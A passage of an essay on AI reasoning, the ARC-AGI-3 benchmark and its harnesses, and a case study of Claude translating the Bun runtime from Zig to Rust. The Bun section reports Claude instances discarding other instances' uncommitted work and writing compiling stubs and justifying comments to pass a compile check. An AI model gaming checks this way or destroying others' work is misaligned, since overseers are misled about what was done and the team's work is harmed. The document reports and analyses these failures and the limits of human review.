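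Other results suggest that combining known skills is easier than finding a new strategy. In *OMEGA* (2025), models learned individual mathematical skills well, but their accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a different kind of solution. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on examples of forward reasoning, backward reasoning or both. Reinforcement learning then helped the models apply what they had learned on problems of up to five steps to problems of six to nine. But models that had seen only one way of reasoning levelled off at about 50 or 60 per cent, because they had no better strategy to select.

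The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually produce any proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to practical numbers of attempts. By that standard, a model that goes from one success in a billion attempts to one in five has gained a new ability, even if it could already produce every step. Their results are strong evidence that the training they studied seldom produced such an improvement, but they studied models with up to 32 billion parameters and left open whether much longer training would change the outcome.

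If Yue and colleagues are right, the imitation account is partly correct, because what a model learned from text would largely determine what later training can bring out. They also found that a small model gained new abilities from learning to copy a stronger model's written reasoning, so imitation can add abilities when the source is better. The direct test for problem 1196 would be to give the pretrained version of GPT-5.4 Pro a few thousand attempts at it, but only OpenAI could run that test.

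## ARC-AGI-3 and the claim of human-level intelligence

In February 2026, *Nature* published a commentary by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran Turing tests with Jones.) The four argue that machines with human-level general intelligence already exist, and they use the industry's term for it, artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their claim covers the abilities of language models as a whole, whereas a proof of an Erdős problem shows ability in one field.

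A month later, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple computer games designed to measure intelligence. Members of the public could solve most of them in a few minutes, but the best language model scored 0.5 per cent. In September a newer model scored 62.7 per cent, or 99.9 per cent with different software around it. How far these scores support the claim in *Nature* depends on what we mean by intelligence.

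### Breadth and depth, without perfection

For Chen and colleagues, general intelligence requires abilities in several fields, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning (breadth), and strong performance in them (depth). They don't set an exact threshold. People clearly have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it, although it calculates better than any person.

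Their main principle is that we should ask no more of machines than of people. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they point out that we judge whether other people understand by their conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads. They think we should judge language models the same way. For the same reason, they don't require perfection. In Johnson's account for the University of California San Diego, Chen says people often expect AGI to know everything and solve every problem, which no person can do.

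Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. At the level of the Turing test, a system can hold an adequate conversation. At expert level, it performs at gold-medal level in olympiads and solves doctoral-level problems in several fields. At superhuman level, it makes revolutionary discoveries. They say the best models have reached expert level. They don't require revolutionary discoveries for general intelligence, because few people ever make one.

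Their replies to objections mostly follow the same principle. Some critics say that intelligence needs a body, but Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio. Others say that models don't set their own goals, but neither did the Oracle of Delphi, which only answered questions. They argue that slow learning doesn't count against intelligence either, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a year. They also say that having a world model only requires being able to predict what would happen if circumstances were different.

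This last reply sets a standard that a system can fail. The network trained on the shortest taxi routes usually couldn't complete a route after a detour, so by this standard it lacked an adequate model of Manhattan's streets. The reply about bodies is weaker. In the discussion at Daily Nous, Daniel Story notes that the commentary defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. He counts controlling one's movements among these, so the alien might be intelligent without having general intelligence in that sense. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects.

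The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from discussing general intelligence to discussing AGI. The difference can matter because OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and an oracle that waits for questions would not qualify. Chen and colleagues reply that such definitions measure profitability, not intelligence.

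### Can a system built to seem intelligent be judged by how it seems?

In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) rejects the idea that we can judge language models as we judge people. He traces this idea to functionalism, which he describes as assuming that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. He argues that engineers now design systems to produce the signs of thought, so judging the systems by those signs is circular. In his view, if a model passes the bar exam, we should say only that it behaves as if it knows the law.

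The argument works well for signs that developers can reward directly. If raters preferred confident answers, a chatbot's confident tone is weak evidence of expertise, just as a waiter's smile is weak evidence of his mood if smiling is part of his job. Salvaggio's examples include a system consoling a lonely person. The user may feel consoled, but a therapist may still think the system has failed.

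It works less well where success doesn't depend on anyone's impression. Salvaggio accepts this for programming, because code either runs or doesn't, and a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. Winning a game is also a result that doesn't depend on impressions. A good test of the intelligence account therefore needs a score that fluent writing can't improve. It also needs unfamiliar tasks, because a model may have seen old questions in training.

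Even a perfect score on such a test probably wouldn't persuade Salvaggio that a model is intelligent, because he describes intelligence as an inner state that makes discernment possible, an impulse to raise and resolve doubts while weighing evidence.

### Success, efficiency or the right kind of process

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They expressed this as a formula:

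Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program can produce. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a 20-bit program about one millionth, so simple environments count for more. A chess program does well in one environment and badly in nearly all the others. Nobody can calculate K in general, so the formula is an ideal rather than a practical test. Under this definition, success in many environments is the evidence for intelligence, much as breadth is for Chen and colleagues. An agent scores no higher for working out a strategy than for having it built in.

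François Chollet, the computer scientist who designed the ARC tests, proposed a different definition from the commentary's in 2019. He measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, meaning how little experience it needs to master them. On this view, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data or hand-written rules. The two chess masters play equally well, but if they started from the same point and practised equally hard, the one who needed a single year is more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

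Other philosophers think that no behaviour is enough, because intelligence also requires the right kind of inner process. In a well-known 1981 argument for this view, Ned Block imagined programmers who write down a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to some length. A machine then looks up the conversation so far and gives the stored reply. Within that length, it would converse as well as a person, but Block thought it would have no more intelligence than a jukebox. In the discussion at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin uses such a lookup table to argue against the commentary, and says that only the programmers would be intelligent.

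Nobody could build this machine. If a conversation allows ten sensible choices at every token, there are 10⁸⁰ possible conversations after just 80 tokens, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin replies that the size doesn't matter, since the example only has to show that good answers and intelligence are different things. This is a fair objection to defining intelligence by good answers, but a much weaker one to language models, because a network with a trillion parameters is far too small to store all the answers and has to work most of them out. Maudlin adds that language models prove an unintelligent system that gives good answers can be smaller than the universe, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

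Maudlin makes a better argument that what we know about how a system came about should affect what we infer from its behaviour. Shoppers can usually recognise real fruit at a glance, but they should look more closely if they know that someone has been making convincing copies. On this view, the strongest evidence comes from inside the network, such as the representation of the board in Othello-GPT or the two paths Claude uses to add numbers. That evidence still leaves open which inner processes count as intelligence, and Maudlin admits that we don't know how human intelligence works either.

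### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 follows Chollet's definition. In each of its 135 games, the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. At each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, then presses a key, clicks on a cell or undoes the last move. One public game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Language models receive the grid as text and are told in a short prompt that they are playing a game and should try to win.

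The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the designers tried to keep knowledge from helping players. They relied only on ideas they expect everyone to have, such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. They used no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. To check that two games were different enough, they asked whether one program could solve both while being at most half as long as two separate solutions. They also used random play to make sure that players couldn't pass levels by luck, except sometimes the easy opening one.

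The Foundation has made 25 of the games public. It keeps the other 110 private so that developers can't store the answers in advance the way Block's programmers did. It uses 55 of the private games to test commercial models and reserves the rest for a competition.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. When it reports that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, it therefore means that at least two testers solved each game, not that every person can solve all of them.

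### How the score works

The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the model's number of actions, then

level score = (h / a)²

with a limit on the bonus for beating the baseline. If people needed 10 actions and the model needed 20, it gets 25 per cent for the level. If it needed 100, the formula gives 1 per cent, although in practice the testers stop a model after five times the human number. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. A model that finishes only the first three levels scores 40 per cent if it matches the baseline on each, and 10 per cent if it needs twice as many actions. A score of 10 per cent therefore doesn't mean that a model solved a tenth of the games.

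The human baseline has changed since the launch. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the original baseline was the second-best of ten players, and the best model scored 0.37 per cent. The Foundation's April paper uses roughly the median of the players who finished the level, which is usually an easier standard, and reports a best score of 0.50 per cent.

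Neither baseline represents the average tester, since both leave out people who never finished a level. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent. The company benefits from a low figure, but the estimate is plausible because each unfinished level counts as zero.

### From 0.5 to 62.7 per cent

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very quickly in 2026. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, gives the scores for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives the score for Opus 5, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score for Astra.

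| Model | Score on the private games |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (at launch, March) | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% |

All of these models had to play without special tools. In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Astra's notes were unusually compact and used a shorthand it had made up. For example, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" records the time, the player's position, whether the player is carrying anything and the direction the player is facing. Other notes listed rules of the game and plans for several moves ahead. These notes, which can be read without a probe, are direct evidence that Astra kept track of the state of a game it had never seen.

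ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models learned to finish the games. But in its most capable setting, with a harness that preserved its reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a model has figured out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

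The measure counts only moves in the game, not the reasoning before each move or what the model learned in training, so a model can score well by thinking for a long time between moves. Astra's run on the standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 per game, while human testers cost about $13 per attempt before bonuses. It isn't obvious that Chollet's general idea of efficiency justifies ignoring cost and training.

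### Does 99.9 per cent measure the model or the system?

The higher score came from what ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter harness. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises older parts of the conversation when they become too long.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
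| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the standard harness at maximum effort.

OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. The model could see its recent moves and short notes about them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead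 of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as many output tokens.

This is a good argument for the adapter. A person who lost her train of thought after every move and kept only her notes would also play badly, and the human testers had no such handicap. The adapter also contains no hints about the games, unlike a harness that researchers at Duke University built after seeing three public games. With that harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game, but still scored 0 per cent on another. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet makes the same distinction, excluding harnesses made for the benchmark but accepting general settings that any customer can use.

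Still, the adapter's score measures a model together with a memory system, and outsiders can't read the reasoning that the system preserves. The score can also make comparisons between models misleading. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, though the two models had used different harnesses. On the standard harness Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement on Sol's 7.8. The Next Web also reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. If that harness was as general as OpenAI's, much of the difference between Opus 5 and Astra may lie in how well each performs without a memory system.

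The 99.9 per cent figure is therefore better evidence of whether an AI system can learn these games as efficiently as people, while the 62.7 per cent figure better measures how far Astra outperforms other models.

The intelligence account predicts Astra's success but has trouble with the launch scores, because Chen and colleagues had declared human-level intelligence a month earlier. They can reply that general intelligence doesn't require every ability, and that the harness deprived the models of their memory. Memory can't be the whole explanation, since Opus 4.6 failed one game even with the Duke harness. The imitation account predicts the low launch scores, because people have left few records of how they learn such games. It can explain Astra only if the model imitates problem-solving in general or its developers trained it on similar games. The claim that models only produce likely text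 fits the results worst, because the winning moves in an unpublished game aren't likely text in any ordinary sense, though Astra may still count as automation.

### Practice on similar games

A private test can lose its value if developers train a model on many similar tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier ARC tests, which used still pictures. Developers can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the solutions that passed. After training on millions of puzzles, little in the private set is unfamiliar to the model. The Foundation noticed that Gemini 3 used the tests' number code for colours, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the test.

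There is some evidence of practice in the newer games too. Guanghan Ning, who runs a private set of puzzle games called Witness, found that Claude Opus 5 improved far less on his games than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below the older Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this pattern fits training on games of a particular kind, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. He tested Opus 5, so his results don't establish whether practice explains Astra's score.

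ARC Prize gives a different reason for not calling Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games cover only a small part of that. They have fixed rules, a narrow format and a definite way to win, unlike most problems outside a game. ARC Prize says it made clear at the launch, before Astra's result, that a perfect score would not prove AGI. But it also describes the gap between AI and people as a moving target and designs each new test around what models still can't do. A series of such tests is good at finding weaknesses, but it can't by itself establish general intelligence, because a high score leads to another test.

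### A test based on compression

Hector Zenil of King's College London objects to ARC tests for another reason. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he says they require human-like behavior, which isn't necessarily intelligent. He and his colleagues built a test around compression and prediction instead. A thousand digits that alternate between 0 and 1 can be compressed into the instruction "write 01 five hundred times". A thousand coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list, and nobody can predict the next toss. Zenil sees science as a search for short descriptions, as when a few laws replace long tables of planetary positions.

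Zenil's team tested how well models such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek could find the key features of data, work back from a result to what produced it, and continue short sequences. Newer versions did worse than older ones. He concludes that developers have optimised models for human-centred tests, which makes them look more intelligent without making them better at abstraction.

If Zenil is right, higher scores on popular tests are poor evidence of general intelligence. But his standard is far above the human level, because he is testing for a "superintelligence" that makes every prediction that can be made, and he says people don't meet it either. Poor results on his test therefore don't contradict Chen and colleagues, who compare models with people. The interview also appeared before Opus 5 and Astra were released. Astra's notes are a small piece of evidence on the other side, because in them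 Astra reduced a long series of pictures to a few rules, the ability Zenil values most. Zenil also says that language models have taken him further than he expected and do some basic abstract reasoning.

### Uneven ability in models and people

OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in graph theory. The model scored over 90 per cent on both earlier ARC tests but 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Astra's progress was also uneven. The Next Web reports that Astra scored 61 when the testing company Artificial Analysis first ran its general index of model ability, no higher than the model it replaced. Astra was better than that model at long office tasks but worse at scientific programming and at reasoning over long documents. (Artificial Analysis moved to a harder version of the index the next day.) Critics take such results as evidence that models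 have a collection of separate skills instead of general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues answer that human ability is uneven too. No individual is good at every cognitive task, and people lack some abilities that other animals have, such as an octopus's independent control of eight arms. They make the same argument about false statements, since people also confidently assert false memories. This is a sound reply to anyone who demands that a machine be good at everything.

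It doesn't fully answer the objection, because the same evidence may justify different conclusions about people and machines. People's strengths and weaknesses follow patterns that we know. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and someone who can prove a new theorem can nearly always learn a simple game. An olympiad medal is therefore good evidence that a person can do many other things. It is weaker evidence for a language model, whose abilities don't go together in the same way. Elisa Freschi, commenting at Daily Nous, says models can make mistakes completely unlike those people make. Another commenter adds that a philosophy professor can usually tell you where her answers are likely to be incomplete, while a model's errors are harder to predict.

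The unevenness changes over time, as the rise from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in about six months shows. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that models reason well in fields that their training text covers and where software can check the answer exactly, and poorly elsewhere. It says human reasoning, by contrast, is not tied to knowledge of a field. That overstates the difference, since people also reason better about familiar subjects. But if the paper is right about models, they should improve fastest at work that software can check, such as mathematics and programming, and a high score there would be a poor guide to how well they do work that software can't check.

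## Porting Bun from Zig to Rust: a language model beside a compiler

When a program is translated into another programming language, software can run tests to check whether the new version still does what the old one did. Classical software has translated programs since the 1950s. A compiler turns a programmer's code into instructions for a processor by following rules that people wrote. In May 2026 a language model translated over half a million lines of code, so the two kinds of translator can be compared on similar jobs.

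The code belonged to Bun, a tool for running and building JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes how he supervised the translation. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and now employs him. Most of the figures are his own, and he has an interest in the result.

### Why Sumner wanted another language

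Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. In Zig, a programmer who reserves memory must also make sure the program releases it exactly once, whichever path the code takes. If the program never releases the memory, its memory use slowly grows. If it uses the memory after releasing it, it may crash or read the wrong data. Bun had many bugs of both kinds. One left about 3 MB unreleased every time a program called Bun's build function.

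Rust's compiler rejects most code that could use memory after releasing it, and a Rust program releases most memory automatically. Sumner had planned to deal with the bugs through a strict style guide, but reviewers would have had to enforce it by hand. He would not have tried rewriting Bun in Rust without a language model, because he thought it would take three engineers about a year, during which they could not have fixed or added anything else.

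### Eleven days

Sumner made the main decisions before Claude translated anything. He chose to port everything at once, and as literally as possible, so that anyone who knew the Zig code would recognise the Rust. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. A second document specified how long the program could use the memory behind each field of each data structure. Sumner tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448.

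The port took about 50 workflows in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness. In a typical workflow, one instance of Claude wrote or corrected some code, two others reviewed it, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer caught a memory error in code that compiled. The code called a library to close a data pipe and then immediately freed the pipe's memory. Because the library closes pipes after a short delay, it would have used the freed memory and then freed it again.

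Up to 64 instances worked at the same time, and at the peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. At first none of the code ran. After one round of restructuring, Rust's compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the harness divided among the instances. The next step was to run Bun's own tests, which were in TypeScript and so worked for both versions. The Linux suite had 60,624 tests with about 1.39 million individual checks. Within two days of the first run on the project's test servers, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23.

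Sumner merged the new code on 14 May, after every test had passed on all six platforms and he had checked that none were skipped. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Claude produced 690 million tokens, or about 680 for each of the 1,009,272 lines in the final change. A line of code contains far fewer tokens, so most of the output must have gone into reasoning, reviews and code that Claude later replaced.

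Early on, several instances shared one copy of the code, and a few ran commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted changes, including other instances' work. Sumner prohibited those commands. When he asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some of the faulty functions with stubs, which compile but don't do what the functions are supposed to do. It also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both problems stopped within a few hours. He generally changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

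### What the tests missed

By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, all since fixed. That is about one for every 28,000 lines of Zig, though the count includes only faults that somebody had noticed. He describes four in detail:

| Behaviour in Zig | Behaviour in the Rust port | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `assert` runs the code inside it in every build | `debug_assert!` disappears from release builds, along with the code inside it | Live updates failed on some React pages |
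| A helper function ignores an odd byte at the end of a text | The replacement function stops the program | Bun crashed on some text files |
| A list of file names grows in blocks of up to 2,048 | A placeholder sets the block size to 64 | Large projects reached the limit at 270,272 names instead of 8.4 million |
| Bun converts colour codes before inserting a name | Bun converts them after inserting the name | The name "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr" |

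Sumner says most of the faults came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. We would expect such faults if models only manipulated linguistic form. But human translators make the same kind of mistake with false friends, such as the Spanish "actual", which means "current". Experienced programmers would probably have made some of these errors too, and nobody has a count from a comparable port by hand. Manipulating form alone also doesn't easily explain how the rest of the program passed 1.39 million checks on its behavior.

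A more serious fault came to light two days after the merge. Rust lets programmers mark a block of code as "unsafe", which leaves them responsible for using memory safely inside it. Random Chaos' *Bun Rust rewrite* describes a bug report about one such block. A program could create a PathString object from a piece of text, release the text, and then read it through the PathString, which accessed memory no longer in use. A programmer could cause this error without writing any unsafe code, although safe Rust is supposed to prevent it. According to *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), the proposed fix was to mark the whole function containing the block as unsafe, which warns anyone who uses it.

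Miri, a tool that runs Rust programs and checks for such errors, had found the fault. According to Rust's documentation, Miri can find errors only in the runs it observes, so a clean result doesn't prove that the code is sound. In July about 4 per cent of Bun's Rust code was still in unsafe blocks, many of which call libraries written in C or C++.

Version 1.4, the first stable release in Rust, appeared on 20 August. The release notes for version 1.4.1 list at least 14 fixes for bugs introduced in 1.4. It is unclear how many of those bugs came from the port, because the developers also rewrote other parts of Bun, including its HTTP modules, between the previous stable version and 1.4.

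The new version also removed many old faults. When Sumner's team built the same project 2,000 times in one process, the last Zig version used 6,745 MB of memory and the Rust version used 609 MB. Prisma, a database company that uses Bun, ran a script that pushed the Zig version past 900 MB after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version stayed below about 120 MB for 4,096 rounds. These results show that the port is useful, but the Zig version had unusual trouble with memory. Sumner says other Zig projects don't have the bugs Bun had. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, recalls in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that Sumner's early work moved fast, taught him a great deal and was mediocre engineering.

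### How a rule-based translator works

C2Rust, an open-source tool, translates C into Rust by rules. It uses an existing C compiler to turn the program into a tree of declarations, expressions and statements, each with its type. For each kind of item in the tree, C2Rust has a rule for writing Rust that does the same. The C statement

`a[i] = x;`

stores x at position i of a list. If a is a pointer, which is the address where the list begins, C2Rust produces something like

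`*a.offset(i as isize) = x;`

This goes to the same address and stores the same value. The developers' aim for the whole translator T can be written as

T(P)(x) = P(x) for every program P and every input x

If each rule preserves the behaviour of its item, and the rules fit together, the equation holds for programs the developers have never seen. It doesn't cover C programs that already misuse memory, because the C standard leaves their behaviour undefined.

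The drawback is that the output still closely resembles C. It uses raw addresses, which Rust's compiler doesn't check, so the code has to be marked as unsafe. A C compiler also expands abbreviations before it builds the tree, so a constant with a helpful name can become a bare number in Rust. Developers find such code hard to read and change, and a memory bug in the original normally remains after translation. To remove it, someone has to work out which part of the program should own each piece of memory. The C code doesn't state this, and it may depend on functions in several files.

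C2Rust could not have translated Bun directly, because it doesn't accept Zig code. Even a perfect equivalent for Zig would have defeated Sumner's purpose, because it would have produced unsafe Rust with the same memory bugs. Claude proposed an owner for each piece of memory, and Rust's compiler could then check most of those choices.

### Rules, repetition and proof

C2Rust's developers wrote its rules, while Claude learned to translate during training. Sumner's porting guide gave Claude some written rules, but Claude could depart from them, so the reviewers had to check for departures. Being able to depart from the guide also helped wherever it offered no good way to translate a piece of code.

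C2Rust produces the same translation every time it is given the same file. A second port by Claude would almost certainly differ in many places, because the software draws tokens at random and each instance's work depended on what the others had already finished. Nobody repeated the port, so the size of the difference is unknown. Classical software isn't always repeatable either. One bug in the old Bun caused a crash only if two threads, parts of the program that run at the same time, reached the same data in a particular order. Bun's developers didn't announce until version 1.4.1 that compiling the same input twice, even on different platforms, gives identical files.

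The grounds for trusting the results differ more. The equation for a rule-based translator covers every input, but a test suite covers only the inputs somebody chose:

P′(xᵢ) = expected result, for i = 1, 2, …, n

where P′ is the new program. Suppose a fault affects one use in 100,000, and each of the 60,624 Linux tests is like a random use. The chance that every test misses the fault is

(1 − 0.00001)^60,624 ≈ 55%

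People download Bun over 22 million times a month. If each download led to just one use, users would still run into the fault about 220 times a month. Developers write tests for cases they expect to cause trouble, so real tests are better than random ones at finding foreseeable faults and worse at finding faults nobody thought of.

Few rule-based translators satisfy the equation, though. CompCert, a C compiler, has a computer-checked proof that most of its translation is correct, but most compiler developers rely on careful design and tests. Bun 1.4.1 fixed faults in its JavaScript engine, which had translated some programs into the wrong instructions. So in practice, the comparison is often between heavily tested rules and a single heavily tested translation. The rules still have an advantage, because every program they translate helps to expose their faults.

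### Faults, failures and scope

When a rule-based translator makes a mistake, a developer can trace it to a rule, correct the rule and run the translator again on every affected program. In the port, developers could find the faulty line of Rust but could not trace it to a particular line in Claude. Sumner could only change the instructions and see whether the mistake stopped. That worked well for the stubs, but it did not guarantee that slightly different instructions would avoid the same mistake. Large classical programs can also be hard to trace. Several of Bun's old crashes depended on rare combinations of events in code that its developers could read in full.

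When a compiler can't translate something, it usually stops with an error message. Claude's stubs kept the work going and hid that part of it was missing. The placeholder of 64 was a similar failure. According to a comment beside it, a later stage would supply the real value, but that never happened and nobody noticed. Both faults look like finished work, so they are harder to find than faults that produce an error message.

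Yet rules can also produce plausible errors. Bun contains a classical translator of its own, which shortens JavaScript programs without, in principle, changing what they do. Until version 1.4.1 it mishandled the line

`var n = n.next, n = n.next`

which moves two places along a chain of items. The shortened version took both steps from the same starting point, so it moved only one place. No error message appeared. The old Zig version of Bun also ran on macOS and Linux without checks on the boundaries of lists, to save time. When one piece of code went a step beyond the end of a list, Zig would have written into whatever memory came next, while the Rust port stopped. In that case, the model's translation failed more openly than the handwritten original.

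C2Rust and Claude differ most in the range of tasks they can do. C2Rust only translates C into Rust, whereas Claude discussed the design, wrote the guide, translated the code, reviewed it, diagnosed crashes and reorganised the program into about 100 packages. A system with this range can also do unwanted things, such as discarding another instance's changes. Instructions were enough to stop that, but not to control tests that could fill the computer's memory or start 10,000 processes, so Sumner used the operating system to limit what the tests could consume. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

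The intelligence account explains this range of work most easily, though Sumner made the plan and kept revising it when something went wrong. The automation account fits the port as a whole, but its claim about likely word sequences doesn't explain how Claude worked back from crash reports to fix faults. The imitation account can explain these fixes if the model has learned how programmers debug as well as what their code looks like.

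### What people can specify and what they can verify

Andrej Karpathy (2025) writes in *Verifiability* that in the 1980s the best predictor of whether computers would take over a job was whether someone could specify the work as a fixed procedure, as with bookkeeping. For trained networks, he argues, the better predictor is whether someone can verify the result, because a network can then practise. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Karpathy gives three conditions: the network must be able to start again, make many attempts, and receive a reward for the good ones.

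Bun's port met these conditions almost perfectly. Claude could rewrite a file as often as necessary, dozens of instances could work at once, and the compiler and tests scored the results automatically. But Karpathy is writing mainly about training, and Claude's parameters did not change during the 11 days. The harness used the results of these checks to select what to correct next, which suggests that verification also helps a model that has finished training. Anthropic reports that its developers moved ten code packages to new languages in a month, but these are the company's own successes and don't give a success rate.

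The contrast between specifying and verifying only partly holds. People can specify how to preserve a program's behaviour, which made C2Rust possible. Nobody has specified how to write Rust that a particular team will find easy to maintain, and Bun's tests couldn't verify that either. Sumner tried to keep the code easy to maintain by porting it literally and reading parts of the old and new code side by side.

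A test suite is also a partial specification, and Bun's developers had built theirs up since 2021. A team without one would have to write it first or be much less certain of the result. A model can pass a weak check without doing the work, as it did by writing stubs when the code only had to compile.

### The people left to supervise

The best guide to how such a system affects the people around it is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined factories and aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder.

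Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had learned by running the process themselves, which their successors would not have done. Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself, over about a year, which must have helped him recognise a bad translation. A developer who has only supervised Claude would find this harder.

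Watching is difficult because people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Also, if a company installs a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the person can't check each decision as it happens. Bainbridge wrote that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task" and can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable overall.

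At ten lines a minute, Sumner would have needed about 1,680 hours, or 42 working weeks, to read the 1,009,272 new lines once. He read some of the code but mostly checked whether the Claude instances reviewing it were catching real differences between the Zig and the Rust. This was a good use of his time, but the reviewers were instances of the same model that wrote the code, so they may share some of its blind spots. The compiler and the tests were valuable partly because they did not depend on Claude.

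Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too late, and concluded that automatic systems "should fail obviously". The stubs are a clear example of what she feared. Unlike the operators of a chemical plant, though, a team porting software doesn't have to react within seconds. Three months passed between the merge and the stable release, and the team used some of that time for 11 rounds of automated security review. Users of Claude Code got the Rust version sooner, in June. Willison (2026) found Bun version 1.4.0 in his copy of Claude Code in July, when the latest public release of Bun was still 1.3.14.

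Few companies will supervise models as closely as Sumner did. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company where models came to write about 90 per cent of proposed code changes after a management mandate. The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to do. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

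These figures imply that people reviewed more than twice as many changes as before. But the number made without human review rose about ninefold, from 11 to 99 (3.1 × 32) for every 100 changes the company used to make. The changes written by models were also larger and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to approval. The company kept up mainly by letting more changes skip human review.

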